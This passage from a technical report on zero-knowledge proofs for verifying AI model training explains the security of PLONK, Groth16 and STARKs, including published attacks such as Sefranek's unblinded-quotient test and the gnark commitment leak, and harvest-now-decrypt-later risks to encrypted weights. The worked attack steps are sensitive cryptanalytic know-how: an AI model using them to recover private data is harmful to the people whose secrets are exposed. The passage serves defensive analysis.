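A two-gate circuit with arithmetic modulo 101 illustrates this. The gates' points are 1 and −1, so Z(X) = X² − 1. Let τ = 9 and z = 4, and suppose the attacker finds that the blinded polynomial is 50 at τ and 25 at z. The wire values could be 5 and 9, in which case f(X) = 7 − 2X and the prover drew ρ₁ = 11 and ρ₂ = 52. They could equally be 20 and 30, with f(X) = 25 − 5X, ρ₁ = 26 and ρ₂ = 32. Every pair of wire values fits, each with exactly one choice of ρ₁ and ρ₂.

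PLONK's designers had argued only informally that their system was zero-knowledge. Sefranek set out to write the missing simulator, found a flaw in the specification, and proved that the corrected version is statistically zero-knowledge. The simulator knows τ and works with single numbers where the honest prover works with polynomials:

1. It picks random values for the three wire polynomials and the wiring polynomial at τ, publishes the corresponding points as commitments, and computes the challenges by hashing, as an honest prover would.
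2. It works out what value the quotient polynomial must have at τ for the circuit's equation to hold there. An honest prover gets this polynomial by a division that leaves no remainder only if the witness is valid. For the simulator it is an ordinary division of one number by another. It then splits the result at random into the three commitments that the format requires.
3. It hashes again to get z and picks random numbers for the four stated values that depend on the witness. The other two belong to public polynomials, so it computes them correctly.
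4. It computes the two opening proofs by dividing by τ − z and τ − zω.

The PLONK forger from the previous section picked all six stated values at random, so an inspector could have recomputed the two public ones and noticed that they were wrong. A more careful forger, who runs the simulator, avoids this detectable error.

The simulated proofs match real ones exactly except in a few rare cases. With p the size of the group, τ or z could land on a gate's point (probability at most n/p each), z or zω could equal τ (1/p each), or the honest prover could meet a division by zero and have to abort (at most 3n/p). Together these give Sefranek's bound of

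(5n + 2)/p.

For a circuit of about a million gates (n = 2²⁰) and p near 2²⁵⁴, that is about 2⁻²³². The total error over many proofs is at most the sum of the individual errors, so an attacker with unlimited computing power who collected a trillion proofs would have an advantage of at most about 2⁻¹⁹². The difference between PLONK's statistical guarantee and Groth16's perfect one has no practical importance at this size.

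### Quantum computers and stored proofs

A quantum computer may process a proof in ways that no ordinary computer can, but it starts from the same string of bits. If real and simulated strings have the same distribution, applying any quantum or classical procedure to them gives results with the same distribution. If the distributions differ slightly, their trace distance limits how well any procedure can distinguish them. Lu and Pappu's *Notions of Quantum Reductions and Impossibility of Statistical NIZK* describes trace distance as a measure of how accurately an unbounded quantum algorithm can tell two states apart. For ordinary strings, it equals the classical statistical distance, so the PLONK bound holds unchanged for quantum attackers.

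Zero-knowledge is harder to prove when the prover and verifier interact, because a quantum verifier can then use a quantum state to choose its messages. In many interactive systems, the prover commits to something, and the verifier then tosses a coin to choose which of two questions to ask. The simulator cannot answer both questions, so it guesses the result of the toss in advance and prepares only for that question. If the guess is wrong, it rewinds the verifier to its earlier state and tries again.

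Ambainis, Rosmanis and Unruh explain in *Quantum Attacks on Classical Proof Systems* why a quantum verifier's state cannot, in general, be saved and restored later. Saving the state would mean copying it, and the no-cloning theorem forbids copying an unknown quantum state. Running the verifier backwards doesn't solve the problem either, because recording any classical information about its answer may already have disturbed the state, as Lombardi, Ma and Spooner (2021) point out in *Post-Quantum Zero Knowledge, Revisited*.

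John Watrous found a way around this for many systems in *Zero-knowledge against quantum attacks*. His method requires the chance of getting the desired reply to be constant, according to Dupuis, Ligez and colleagues (2026) in *Post-Quantum Perfect Zero-Knowledge Arguments for NP From Any One-Way Permutation*. It works for a coin toss that the verifier cannot link to the simulator's guess. Under suitable assumptions, it gives every NP statement an interactive zero-knowledge proof that is safe against quantum verifiers, according to *Zero-knowledge proof systems for QMA* (2016).

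Other classic protocols took longer to analyze. Watrous's method does not apply to one that proves two networks have different structures. The simulator for this protocol has to extract a secret from the verifier and then continue the conversation normally. Lombardi and colleagues showed how to do this without noticeably disturbing the verifier's state, and so proved that this protocol and two others from the 1980s and 1990s are zero-knowledge against quantum verifiers.

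*Improving Quantum Oblivious Transfer using Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) calls post-quantum zero-knowledge proofs "famously harder to obtain" than classical ones. In October 2026, Dupuis and colleagues showed that all NP statements have perfectly zero-knowledge interactive arguments that are secure against quantum attackers, assuming only that some permutation is easy to compute and hard for a quantum computer to invert. But these arguments have weak soundness. A cheater's chance of success in a single run is bounded by 14/15, so the parties would need about 1,300 runs in succession to bring the bound below 2⁻¹²⁸.

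None of this threatens Groth16 or PLONK, because their simulators use the trapdoor and never rewind the verifier. *General Properties of Quantum Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2007) reports that Damgård, Fehr and Salvail assumed a common reference string to avoid the rewinding problem. Although the trapdoor is a liability for soundness, it makes the quantum analysis of zero-knowledge almost trivial.

### Whether both guarantees can be unconditional

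Ideally, the proof would be sound against a developer with unlimited computing power and zero-knowledge against an inspector with unlimited computing power. The previous section explained why a succinct proof almost certainly cannot meet the first condition. Giving up succinctness would not be enough to get both. *Unconditional Characterizations of Non-interactive Zero-Knowledge* (Pass and shelat, 2005) shows that proofs of any length that use a public reference string can have both properties only for a limited class of statements.

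Their argument is easiest to follow when the simulator has to create the string before it sees the statement, as in Groth16 and PLONK. Consider a procedure that creates a string this way, simulates a proof of a given statement, and runs the verifier. If the statement is true, the verifier almost always accepts. If the verifier also accepted some false statement with noticeable probability, simulated strings would often allow a proof of that statement. Honest strings almost never do, because the system is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. An observer with unlimited time could therefore tell simulated strings from honest ones by trying all possible proofs under each string, which statistical zero-knowledge rules out. So the procedure quickly decides whether a given statement is true, using one extra bit of advice for each statement length. Hardly anyone expects such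 a procedure to exist for all NP statements.

Pass and shelat get a weaker limit if the simulator may see the statement before creating the string. The system then works only for problems in which a short conversation with an all-powerful prover can establish whether a statement is true or false. If that class included every NP problem, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Pappu (2025) adds in *Certified-Everlasting Quantum NIZK Proofs* that a similar limit applies to interactive protocols, and that there is evidence it would also apply to quantum protocols.

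The limit depends on the prover and the verifier seeing the same string. Pass and shelat show that both properties are possible for every NP statement if a trusted dealer privately gives the two parties different, related strings. The dealer chooses random bits and splits each one into, say, 100 pairs of shares, where the two shares of a pair differ if the bit is 1 and match if it is 0. The prover receives all the shares, and the verifier receives one share from each pair, chosen at random. The verifier learns nothing about the bit from one share of each pair. To lie about the bit later, the prover must change one share in every pair without changing any share the verifier holds, which succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The prover then uses these bits to construct a zero-knowledge proof.

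A developer and an inspector could in principle use this, but they would have to trust the dealer, and no other inspector could check the result. The setup also covers only one statement, or a number of statements fixed in advance. The proof would be long, because the prover has to reveal 100 pairs for every bit it opens.

Pappu constructs a compromise in which the proof is a quantum state. It is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power, but at first it is only computationally zero-knowledge. After checking the proof, the inspector returns the state. If the developer's test confirms that the inspector has given it up, whatever the inspector kept reveals nothing, even to someone who later has unlimited computing power. An ordinary proof could not work this way, because the inspector could always keep a copy. One version requires the developer to generate proofs in superposition.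 Another needs only single-qubit measurements, but the two parties must share entangled particles beforehand.

Groth16 and PLONK are sound only against provers with limited computing power, which raises the question of how well even this limited guarantee can be justified. A developer normally chooses its statement after the reference string is public, so the inspector needs adaptive soundness, which covers statements chosen this way. Cryptographers would like to derive adaptive soundness from a falsifiable assumption, meaning one that can be stated as a game in which an efficient referee can tell whether an attacker has won.

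Rafael Pass showed in 2013 that the standard method, a black-box reduction, cannot do this for statistically zero-knowledge arguments about all NP statements. Such a reduction uses a successful cheater to break the underlying assumption without looking at how the cheater works. Lu and Pappu extended the result to protocols that use quantum computation and communication, and to quantum reductions, as long as the reduction sends the cheater only classical queries. Both results assume that certain functions are hard to invert, and Lu and Pappu's result assumes they are hard even for quantum computers.

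The obstacle limits the evidence for soundness, but such systems may still be sound. Abe and Fehr built a perfectly zero-knowledge system with adaptive soundness, although Lu and Pappu note that it needs a non-standard assumption. Groth proved Groth16 sound in the generic group model, and justified this partly by citing an earlier theorem of Gentry and Wichs that rules out succinct arguments based on standard falsifiable assumptions. Lipmaa and colleagues' proof for PLONK uses falsifiable assumptions, but it also treats the hash function as perfectly random, so these results do not apply to it.

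Static soundness is easier to justify. It protects the inspector only if the false statement was fixed before the reference string was created. Lu and Pappu cite a statistically zero-knowledge system of this kind based on learning with errors, a problem about noisy linear equations with no known efficient quantum algorithm. Its proofs are not succinct, but known quantum attacks break neither its soundness nor its zero-knowledge. An inspector could rely on static soundness by having a new string generated after the developer had published its commitments and fixed the rest of the statement.

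## When secrets are exposed after all: missing blinding, commitments and encrypted files

The guarantee in the previous section covers a correctly made proof under a correctly generated reference string. If the prover's software left out some of the random masking, or a dishonest party made the reference string, an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms may still learn something about old weights or data. The developer also publishes commitments and sometimes sends files, and the proof's zero-knowledge property protects neither. Some of these leaks only confirm a correct guess, while others give the attacker a complete copy of the model.

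### PLONK before June 29, 2022

A PLONK prover combines its circuit's equations into one polynomial and divides it by the vanishing polynomial Z(X). For a circuit of n gates, the resulting quotient T(X) has degree up to 3n + 5, about three times as high as the reference string allows. The prover therefore cuts it into a low, a middle and a high piece, with

T(X) = T_low(X) + Xⁿ⁺²·T_mid(X) + X²ⁿ⁺⁴·T_high(X),

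and commits to each piece separately.

Until June 29, 2022, the prover in the PLONK specification committed to these three pieces of the quotient without blinding them, a flaw that Sefranek found. A simulator could compute the value of the whole quotient at τ, but p² different triples of values for the pieces would add up to it. Only one triple matched what an honest prover would have produced, and which one it was depended on the witness.

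The corrected prover draws two more random numbers, ρ₁₀ and ρ₁₁. It adds ρ₁₀Xⁿ⁺² to the low piece and subtracts ρ₁₀ from the middle one, then adds ρ₁₁Xⁿ⁺² to the middle piece and subtracts ρ₁₁ from the high one. The total stays the same, but the values of the pieces now depend on the witness only through the total.

Sefranek's attack on the old version uses the smallest possible circuit, a single gate that multiplies two secret numbers w₁ and w₂. With one gate, Z(X) is X − 1, and the prover masks the two inputs as

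A(X) = (ρ₁X + ρ₂)(X − 1) + w₁ and B(X) = (ρ₃X + ρ₄)(X − 1) + w₂.

The quotient includes A(X)·B(X) divided by X − 1, so its highest term is ρ₁ρ₃X³. The middle piece starts at X³, so it is the single number ρ₁ρ₃.

Suppose the attacker has two candidate witnesses and wants to know which one the prover used. It proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the discrete logarithms of τG₁ and of the commitments to A, B and the middle piece. This gives τ, A(τ), B(τ) and ρ₁ρ₃. The proof states A(z) and B(z) openly.
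2. Assume that a candidate value of w₁ is right, and solve two linear equations for ρ₁ and ρ₂:
   τρ₁ + ρ₂ = (A(τ) − w₁)/(τ − 1) and zρ₁ + ρ₂ = (A(z) − w₁)/(z − 1).
3. Find ρ₃ from B and the candidate value of w₂ in the same way.
4. Multiply ρ₁ by ρ₃ and compare the result with the number in the middle piece.

This example again uses arithmetic modulo 101, with τ = 9 and z = 4. The prover's secret numbers are 3 and 5. The attacker finds A(9) = 68, A(4) = 81, B(9) = 41 and B(4) = 80, and the middle piece is 24.

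| | Guess: 3 × 5 | Guess: 2 × 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 9ρ₁ + ρ₂ | 46 | 84 |
| 4ρ₁ + ρ₂ | 26 | 60 |
| ρ₁ | 4 | 25 |
| 9ρ₃ + ρ₄ | 55 | 80 |
| 4ρ₃ + ρ₄ | 25 | 58 |
| ρ₃ | 6 | 65 |
| ρ₁ρ₃ | 24 | 1,625 ≡ 9 |

Only 3 × 5 gives the right product. Sefranek proves that the test fails to tell the two witnesses apart with probability at most 7/(p − 2), where p is the size of the group. It can fail because of a division by zero or because the wrong witness happens to give the right product. With p near 2²⁵⁴, the probability of failure is less than 2⁻²⁵¹.

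The attack can test a guess at the secret but cannot extract it. In the example, the middle piece gives one equation in two unknown inputs. For every value of w₁ except one, exactly one w₂ fits, so 100 of the 10,201 possible pairs pass the test, and nothing else in the proof distinguishes them. An attacker who had already narrowed the secret down to a few pairs would probably learn it, but one who knew nothing about it would still have 100 candidates.

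In larger circuits, the attacker can likewise recover all nine of the old prover's masking numbers from a guessed witness and then check the three pieces. But the guess has to cover every secret value in the circuit, which in the running example includes the random strings inside the developer's two commitments. Even an attacker with the right dataset and weights would have to guess those strings, which is infeasible if they are 32 bytes long. The flaw removes the guarantee against attackers with unlimited computing power, but a quantum attacker would probably gain little from an old PLONK proof about properly committed data.

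Each old proof can leak at most two numbers modulo p, or about 64 bytes, because a simulator can imitate everything in the proof except the division into pieces, which has only p² possibilities. A model with a billion 16-bit weights takes up two gigabytes, so an attacker who started with no information about the weights would need more than 30 million old proofs about the same model to determine them.

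Sefranek left open whether the old version was computationally zero-knowledge. The question matters only for attackers who cannot compute discrete logarithms, because an attacker who can compute them needs only four, plus some simple arithmetic, to run the one-gate attack.

Correcting the specification did not correct software that followed the earlier text. Almost three years after the correction, Ciobotaru, Peter and colleagues (2025) presented *Exploiting Vulnerable Implementations of ZK-based Cryptographic Schemes Used in the Ethereum Ecosystem* at the Real World Crypto conference, describing the same missing masks in an implementation they had come across. The omission is easy to make because the prover computes the quotient from polynomials that it has already masked. Ordinary testing won't reveal it, because the extra masks cancel when the verifier recombines the three pieces, so proofs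 with and without them pass the same check.

### Proofs without blinding

A proof can be short and sound without masking. According to Fuchsbauer, one of the original purposes of succinct proofs was to let a client check work it had given to a powerful server. A server with no secrets needs no masking. But software that omits masking is dangerous when someone uses it on private data, assuming that a succinct proof must also be zero-knowledge.

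Without its random numbers r and s, Groth16 would no longer hide the witness. In the previous section's example, two witnesses had U = 30 and U = 55, and the mask rδ turned both into A = 10. Without the mask, the proof would show 30 or 55. An attacker with a complete guess at the witness could also check it without a quantum computer. A prover that uses no randomness gives the same proof every time, so the attacker could run it on the guess and compare the results.

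Succinctness limits the damage, because a 480-byte proof cannot reveal more than 480 bytes about the witness. Hopwood observes in *Post-Quantum Zcash*, a talk on the cryptocurrency's exposure to quantum computers, that failures of zero-knowledge tend to be mild for this reason. The limit protects a two-gigabyte model well but does not protect a secret shorter than the proof, and it is looser for unblinded STARKs, whose proofs are much longer.

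One such failure affected gnark, a popular software library for making proofs. Leip, in *Two Vulnerabilities in gnark's Groth16 Proofs*, explains that the library had extended Groth16 so that a circuit could use a random challenge derived from some of its secret values. The prover took the terms for those values out of the proof's third point and published them separately as

D = a₁K₁ + a₂K₂ + …,

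where the a's are the secret values and the K's are public points. It then hashed D to get the challenge. Since D contained no random term, anyone could guess the secret values, compute the sum and see whether it matched.

Leip's example is a prover who wants to show that 30 is not prime without revealing which factors it knows. There are six possibilities, counting 2 × 15 and 15 × 2 separately, and an attacker can try them all. The circuit did not explicitly include a commitment, but gnark made one internally to check that the factors were small enough. gnark's developers fixed the problem in version 0.11.0.

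Tenable's *CVE-2024-45040*, a public description of the flaw, says that guessing is infeasible if the committed values have a large range or if there are many of them. A large range gives weaker protection against an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms. If the prover committed to a single value, then D = a₁K₁, and the attacker can recover a₁, however large, as the discrete logarithm of D to the base K₁. If the prover committed to several values, the attacker obtains one linear equation relating them, which is enough to recover a few small numbers but not millions.

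### Reference strings made by a dishonest party

So far we have assumed that an honest ceremony generates the reference string. An inspector worried about forged proofs would rather generate the string itself, to be sure that the developer doesn't have the trapdoor. The developer would then need to know whether the inspector could construct the string so that proofs made with it leak the weights.

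This has happened with a different kind of secret. Fuchsbauer recounts an attack by Campanelli and three colleagues on a scheme for selling information over the Bitcoin network. The seller of a Sudoku solution proves that an encrypted file contains the solution, and the buyer pays for the key. The buyer generates the reference string so that the seller can't cheat. But a buyer who generated it dishonestly could learn something about the solution from the proof and then decline to pay. The scheme used Pinocchio, an older pairing-based system, as implemented in the libsnark library.

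Subversion zero-knowledge, which Bellare and colleagues defined, rules this out. For any efficient program that makes a reference string, there must be a simulator that outputs a string, the random choices with which the program would have made it, and proofs of true statements, without using their witnesses. No efficient attacker should be able to distinguish these from a real string, the real random choices and real proofs.

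To make those proofs, the simulator must get the trapdoor from the program that made the string. Fuchsbauer assumes that nobody can produce the points P, sP and s²P, together with matching points in the curve's second group, without knowing s. Under this assumption, the simulator can extract τ from the program that made a Groth16 string, and then extract δ in the same way.

A dishonest party can make a valid common reference string without knowing α, by choosing the point αG₁ at random, so α cannot be extracted. Fuchsbauer therefore designed a simulator that needs only τ and δ, and proved that Groth16 is subversion-zero-knowledge as long as the prover checks the string before first using it.

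The check confirms that α, β, γ, δ and Z(τ) are not zero and uses pairings to test that all the other points are consistent with them. For example, δ must not be zero because the honest prover hides U by publishing U + rδ, which would equal U if δ were zero. The developer has to run the check only once for each string. The Pinocchio string in libsnark did not contain enough information for a full check, but Fuchsbauer showed that adding four group elements fixes this.

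The definition covers only efficient attackers, and the theorem depends on an assumption about what the string's maker knows, so neither obviously applies to a quantum computer. However, Fuchsbauer also proved, without any assumption, that under any string that passes the check, two witnesses for the same statement give Groth16 proofs with exactly the same distribution. This alone would not help the Sudoku seller, because a puzzle with one solution has no second witness to confuse with the first.

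But a discrete-log attacker can compute the trapdoor of any string that passes the check. It can then run the simulator itself, so the developer's proof gives it nothing it could not have made alone. Against this attacker, the developer's privacy depends on the check and not on the assumption about what the string's maker knew.

PLONK needs a similar precaution, because its masks are zero at the gates' points. An honest ceremony is very unlikely to set τ to one of those points, but a dishonest party could do so deliberately. In the two-gate example from the previous section, the gates' points were 1 and −1 and the wire values were 5 and 9. With τ = −1, the mask would disappear from the commitment, leaving 9G₁.

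The developer can detect this trick by checking whether two points in the string, τⁿG₁ and G₁, are equal, which happens exactly when τ is a gate's point. It can also prevent the trick by adding its own randomness to the string before anyone uses it.

### Commitments to weights and data

How much the developer's public commitments give away depends on how it made them.

A Pedersen commitment, mG + rH, hides the number m perfectly. Leip explains that the random term rH is a uniformly random point, so the sum is too, whatever m is. For every m from 0 to 100, exactly one r produces the toy commitment 100G from the section on soundness. This is also why a cheating developer could reopen it as different data.

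The attacker learns nothing about a billion weights or a single short record from such a commitment, provided that r is uniform, secret and fresh. Reusing r would undo the protection. Suppose a developer committed to two versions of a number with the same r. Subtracting one commitment from the other removes rH and leaves (m − m′)G, from which the attacker can compute the exact change. With a list of weights, each under its own base point, the difference would give one equation relating all the changes. A developer that commits to every saved version of a model should therefore draw a new r each time. (If the developer derives r from a seed by hashing, as in Zcash's remedy for reopened notes, hiding also depends on the hash function and on keeping the seed secret.)

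#### KZG commitments without a mask

Suppose the developer instead uses its weights as the coefficients of a polynomial f and publishes the plain KZG commitment f(τ)G₁. The attacker in Sefranek's proof reads f(τ) directly from such a commitment. Since it can also compute τ, it has one linear equation in the weights:

w₀ + w₁τ + w₂τ² + … = f(τ).

For the earlier toy polynomial f(X) = 5X + 5 with τ = 9, the commitment gives w₀ + 9w₁ ≡ 50 modulo 101. If the weights could be any numbers from 0 to 100, 101 pairs would fit. But if the attacker knows that each weight lies between 0 and 9, only the pair w₀ = 5, w₁ = 5 fits.

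At full size, one equation carries about 254 bits of information, while a billion 16-bit weights contain 16 billion bits. The equation would rule out all but one in 2²⁵⁴ of the possible models, but an enormous number would remain. An attacker who knew nothing about the weights beforehand would need about 63 million independent equations to determine them all.

A short record is at much greater risk. Ten 16-bit numbers contain 160 bits, so almost certainly only one set of ten fits the equation. The attacker could use lattice reduction, a standard technique for finding small solutions to such equations, which handles ten unknowns easily without trying every set. The same applies to gnark's old commitments if the prover committed to only a few small values.

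A record is safer in a commitment to a large dataset, because the one equation then also contains all the other unknown records. This protection fails if the attacker already has the others. For example, if a developer added one private record to a public dataset, the attacker could subtract the public part and solve for the private record. The developer can prevent this by adding a random multiple of a vanishing polynomial before committing, as PLONK does with its wire polynomials.

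#### Hashes without a salt

An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms has no special advantage against a hash, but may not need one. If the developer hashed a record without adding a random string (a salt), anyone can guess the record, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. There are ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash all of them in seconds. An unsalted hash of a short record with few plausible values gives little protection, even against today's computers.

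Model weights can't feasibly be guessed, so the test works only for someone who already has an exact copy. Changing a single bit gives a different fingerprint, so a copy rounded to lower precision would not match. An attacker could mainly use the test to confirm that a leaked file is the genuine model, which might matter to someone buying stolen weights but would not help anyone obtain them.

A developer may also hash its records separately and combine the hashes in a tree, so that it can later reveal one record and prove that it belonged to the dataset. The proof for that record includes the hash of its neighbour. If the records are unsalted, anyone who sees the proof can test guesses about the neighbour. Giving each record its own secret 32-byte salt prevents this, because an attacker would also have to guess the salt, which would take about 2¹²⁸ steps even with Grover's algorithm.

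### Files stored now and decrypted later

An attacker could get far more from an encrypted copy of the model than from any of the leaks above. Suppose a developer sends its weights to a second data centre or deposits a copy with a regulator. The two sides commonly agree on an encryption key by the elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman method. Each picks a secret number, multiplies G by it and sends the result to the other. Each then multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number. This gives both sides the same point, and they derive the key from it.

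On the seven-element curve from the first section, the developer might pick 3 and send 3G = (11, 8), while the regulator picks 4 and sends 4G = (11, 5). Both can compute the shared key 12G, which equals 5G = (8, 8) because the multiples repeat every seven steps. An eavesdropper sees (11, 8) and (11, 5), and if they can work out that the first is 3G, they can multiply the second by 3 to get the key.

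The eavesdropper can record the two points and the encrypted file during the transfer, keep them for years, and compute one discrete logarithm when a quantum computer becomes available. This reveals the entire two-gigabyte file, which no number of correctly made proofs would have revealed. *Harvest Now Decrypt Later* (Mascelli and Rodden, 2025) examines this risk for the privacy of data on distributed ledgers.

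*Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy*, an analysis written in 2026 with AI assistance, argues that this makes encryption more urgent to replace than signatures. If forgery becomes possible, a blockchain's users can, with difficulty, freeze accounts and change keys. But nobody can re-encrypt a file that an attacker has already stored. The analysis adds that an attacker doesn't need to eavesdrop on a blockchain, because it publishes the encrypted data permanently.

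#### What a quantum attacker could read in Zcash

Zcash is a useful test case because its ledger contains succinct proofs, commitments and encrypted data. Hopwood lists the Zcash security properties that depend on discrete logarithms. The list includes the proof systems, Groth16 and Halo 2, only for their role in preventing counterfeiting, and it includes privacy because of the encryption.

The sender of a private Zcash payment publishes a proof, commitments to the amounts, and an encrypted note for the recipient. Zcash's developers concluded that the proofs would be useless to an attacker who had the whole ledger and could compute discrete logarithms, because they are perfectly or statistically zero-knowledge. They concluded the same about the value commitments, because these are Pedersen commitments, which hide the amounts perfectly.

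The encrypted notes are vulnerable if the attacker knows the recipient's address. An address contains two points, and the key for reading incoming payments is the number that multiplies one to give the other. As a developer explains in the forum thread *Long term privacy*, the attacker can find this key by computing one discrete logarithm. The attacker can then scan the ledger for notes that the key decrypts and read their amounts and any attached messages, but does not learn who sent the money or when the recipient spent it.

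If the attacker does not know the address, it has no discrete logarithm to compute. One estimate in the thread was that an attacker could find the key of an unknown address with about 2⁸⁸ operations, but the developers later withdrew it. That much work might produce a list of candidates that includes the sender's one-time secret, but the attacker could not identify the right one without the address. The best attack the developers then knew was a Grover search over possible keys, which would take about 2¹²⁷ steps. They did not settle whether an attacker could tell that two notes went to the same unknown address.

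This analysis is informal and comes from the system's designers. It is still more specific than *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy*, which warns that a quantum attacker could decrypt every balance and transfer ever committed to a shielded pool. That warning is too broad for Zcash because, according to Zcash's proposal for recoverable notes, privacy should survive against quantum attackers who do not know the notes' addresses.

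In practice, many addresses will not stay secret. People publish them to collect donations, or send them through messaging apps whose encryption a quantum computer could also break. Hopwood advises users to send addresses only through Signal or iMessage, which have added protection against quantum computers, and to turn on disappearing messages. Users should also avoid putting a return address in a payment's message, because an attacker who could read one person's notes would find other people's addresses there and could go on to read their notes as well.

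#### What this means for a developer's files

A developer that sends encrypted weights usually lacks even the protection of a secret address. In the exchange described above, both points are sent unencrypted, so anyone who recorded the transfer has all the data needed for the attack. An inspection scheme that required developers to deposit encrypted models with a regulator could therefore expose more than its proofs would.

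The safest choice is not to send the encrypted file. A Zcash sender has to get the note to the recipient somehow, although *Long term privacy* points out that the two could exchange it directly and put dummy data on the ledger, because the proof does not check the encrypted part. An inspector who accepts a proof about training does not need the weights, so the developer can keep them on its own machines and publish only the proof and well-made commitments.

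If a transfer is unavoidable, the developer can use a key exchange designed to resist quantum computers. Hopwood describes X-Wing, which combines an ordinary elliptic-curve exchange with ML-KEM, a standardised method based on lattice problems. An attacker would have to break both to read the file. An X-Wing public key takes 1,216 bytes, which is awkward for a Zcash address, since people copy and paste those, but negligible next to a two-gigabyte file. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy* reports that Chrome, iMessage, Amazon's cloud service and Cloudflare have already introduced quantum-resistant key exchange, so some developers may be using it without having chosen to.

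None of this protects transfers that someone has already recorded, which matters more the longer their contents stay valuable. Hopwood quotes two forecasts from January 2025. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security thought it highly likely that a quantum computer able to break cryptography would exist within 16 years. The cryptographer Dan Bernstein gave a median date of 2032 for a public demonstration and 2029 for a well-funded private attack, though not necessarily on keys of the size now in use. The weights of a model from 2026 may have little commercial value by then, but medical records or instructions for making a pathogen could still be dangerous to reveal.

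## STARKs compared on soundness and on zero-knowledge

STARKs depend on hash functions both to stop the developer from cheating and to keep the witness secret, so computing discrete logarithms does not help an attacker. Their soundness is therefore much safer against a quantum computer than that of Groth16 or PLONK. Their zero-knowledge is weaker, and some widely used STARK software does not provide it.

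### A STARK for a computation with four rows

David Wong introduces STARKs through a deliberately inefficient protocol. The prover writes every step of the computation into a table, called the execution trace, and sends the whole table to the verifier, who checks each row against the next. With a STARK, the verifier gets almost the same assurance from only a few cells of the table.

Suppose the developer claims to know a secret number that gives 16 when squared three times, modulo 17. (Earlier examples used 101, but this method needs groups of 4 and 8 numbers, which 17 provides.) The secret is 3, so the trace is 3, 9, 13, 16, and only the last entry is public. Eight different starting numbers lead to 16, so the secret can't be determined from the statement alone.

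The prover begins by turning the trace into a polynomial. It assigns the four rows to the points 1, 4, 16 and 13, which are successive powers of 4, and finds the polynomial of degree at most 3 that passes through the trace:

f(X) = 6 + 13X + 2X² − X³.

The prover then evaluates f at eight other points. This step, the low-degree extension, encodes the four numbers as a longer list, so changing one row changes most of the list. The prover hashes the eight values in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, which is the root of a Merkle tree. The prover publishes the root and can later reveal any single value together with the three neighbouring hashes that link it to the root.

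Every row must be the square of the row before. If X is one row's point, the next row's point is 4X, so f(4X) − f(X)² must be zero at 1, 4 and 16. This happens exactly when

q(X) = (f(4X) − f(X)²) / ((X − 1)(X − 4)(X − 16))

is a polynomial, here −X³ + 4X + 1. The prover commits to its values in a second Merkle tree. It treats the public result in the same way, since f equals 16 at the last row exactly when f(X) − 16 is divisible by X − 13.

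A developer with a bad trace can still do the divisions point by point, because none of the eight points makes a denominator zero. Suppose it claims that the result is 15, which no starting number gives, and uses the trace 3, 9, 13, 15. The values of q are then as follows:

| Point x | 3 | 6 | 12 | 7 | 14 | 11 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest f(x) | 2 | 8 | 14 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 16 |
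| Honest q(x) | 3 | 13 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 6 | 15 | 10 |
| q(x) from the false trace | 0 | 16 | 4 | 11 | 16 | 4 | 10 | 11 |

The honest values of q lie on a polynomial of degree 3, unlike the false ones. The verifier has to detect this difference without reading the whole list.

### The low-degree test

STARKs use a test called FRI, which repeatedly folds a list to half its length. The verifier picks a random number β, and the prover combines the values at x and −x into one value at x²:

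(q(x) + q(−x))/2 + β·(q(x) − q(−x))/(2x).

If the list came from a polynomial of degree 3, the first fold gives a list from a polynomial of degree 1, and the second gives a constant list. With β = 2 for the first fold and β = 5 for the second, the honest list becomes 8, 5, 10, 13 after the first fold and 16, 16 after the second. The false list becomes 14, 12, 15, 11 and then 1, 0, which is not constant.

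The prover commits to each folded list before it learns the next challenge, and finally publishes the constant. The cheating developer has two different values and can publish only one of them, say 1. The verifier then picks random starting points and follows each through the folds. From 3, for example, it would:

1. Open f(3) and f(12) and check that they give the stated value of q(3). In the honest case this is (14 − 2²)/9 ≡ 3.
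2. Open q at 3 and at 14 (which is −3) and check that they fold to the committed value at 9.
3. Open the folded list at 9 and at 8 (which is −9) and check that they fold to the published constant.

A query starting at 6, 11, 7 or 10 would reveal the false claim, because it would give 0 where the developer published 1, but a query starting at 3, 14, 12 or 5 would not. Each random query therefore has a one-half chance of exposing this cheat, and with 40 independent queries the developer would escape detection about once in a trillion attempts.

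Practical STARKs combine q and the other quotients, with random weights, into one list before folding. Many also require the prover to give the polynomials' values at a random point that the list doesn't cover. The proof consists mostly of opened values and the hashes that link them to the roots. In a tree with four million leaves, each opening needs 22 hashes, or 704 bytes, so a hundred openings take about 70 kilobytes.

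The prover derives the challenges by hashing, as in PLONK, and the inspector repeats the calculation, so no inspector has to be online to pick them.

### How a cheater could attack the hash

The hash commits the developer to a table and generates the verifier's challenges, and a cheating developer could attack either use. It could look for two different tables with the same Merkle root, then answer each query from whichever table passes. Or it could keep a bad table and look for challenges that miss the errors. If the toy verifier made three queries, one bad table in eight would pass. The developer could keep changing some harmless detail, which gives a new root and new challenges, until the challenges missed the errors. The chance of success per attempt must therefore be so small that nobody can make enough attempts.

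#### Collisions and preimages

Finding an input that produces a given 256-bit hash (a preimage search) would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps with Grover's algorithm. *Security and trust model*, documentation for the hash-based proof system ProveKit, gives this as the reason for treating such hashes as secure against quantum computers.

But Merkle trees need collision resistance, which is easier to break because the attacker may choose both inputs. An ordinary computer needs about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a collision, since two of that many random hashes are likely to match. A quantum algorithm by Brassard, Høyer and Tapp reduces this to about 2⁸⁵. It stores 2⁸⁵ hashes, then uses Grover's algorithm to look for another input whose hash matches one of them. The stored hashes would fill about a billion billion gigabytes, and the quantum computer would have to search them all in superposition. A later algorithm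 by Chailloux, Naya-Plasencia and Schrottenloher needs only a small quantum memory but takes about 2¹⁰² steps. Even 2⁸⁵ steps of a microsecond each would take one machine over a trillion years.

The difference also matters for commitments. If a developer published an honest hash of its dataset and later wants to substitute another dataset, it has to find one that matches that hash, which takes about 2¹²⁸ quantum steps. A developer that planned to cheat from the start could look for two datasets with the same hash before publishing anything.

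#### Lucky challenges

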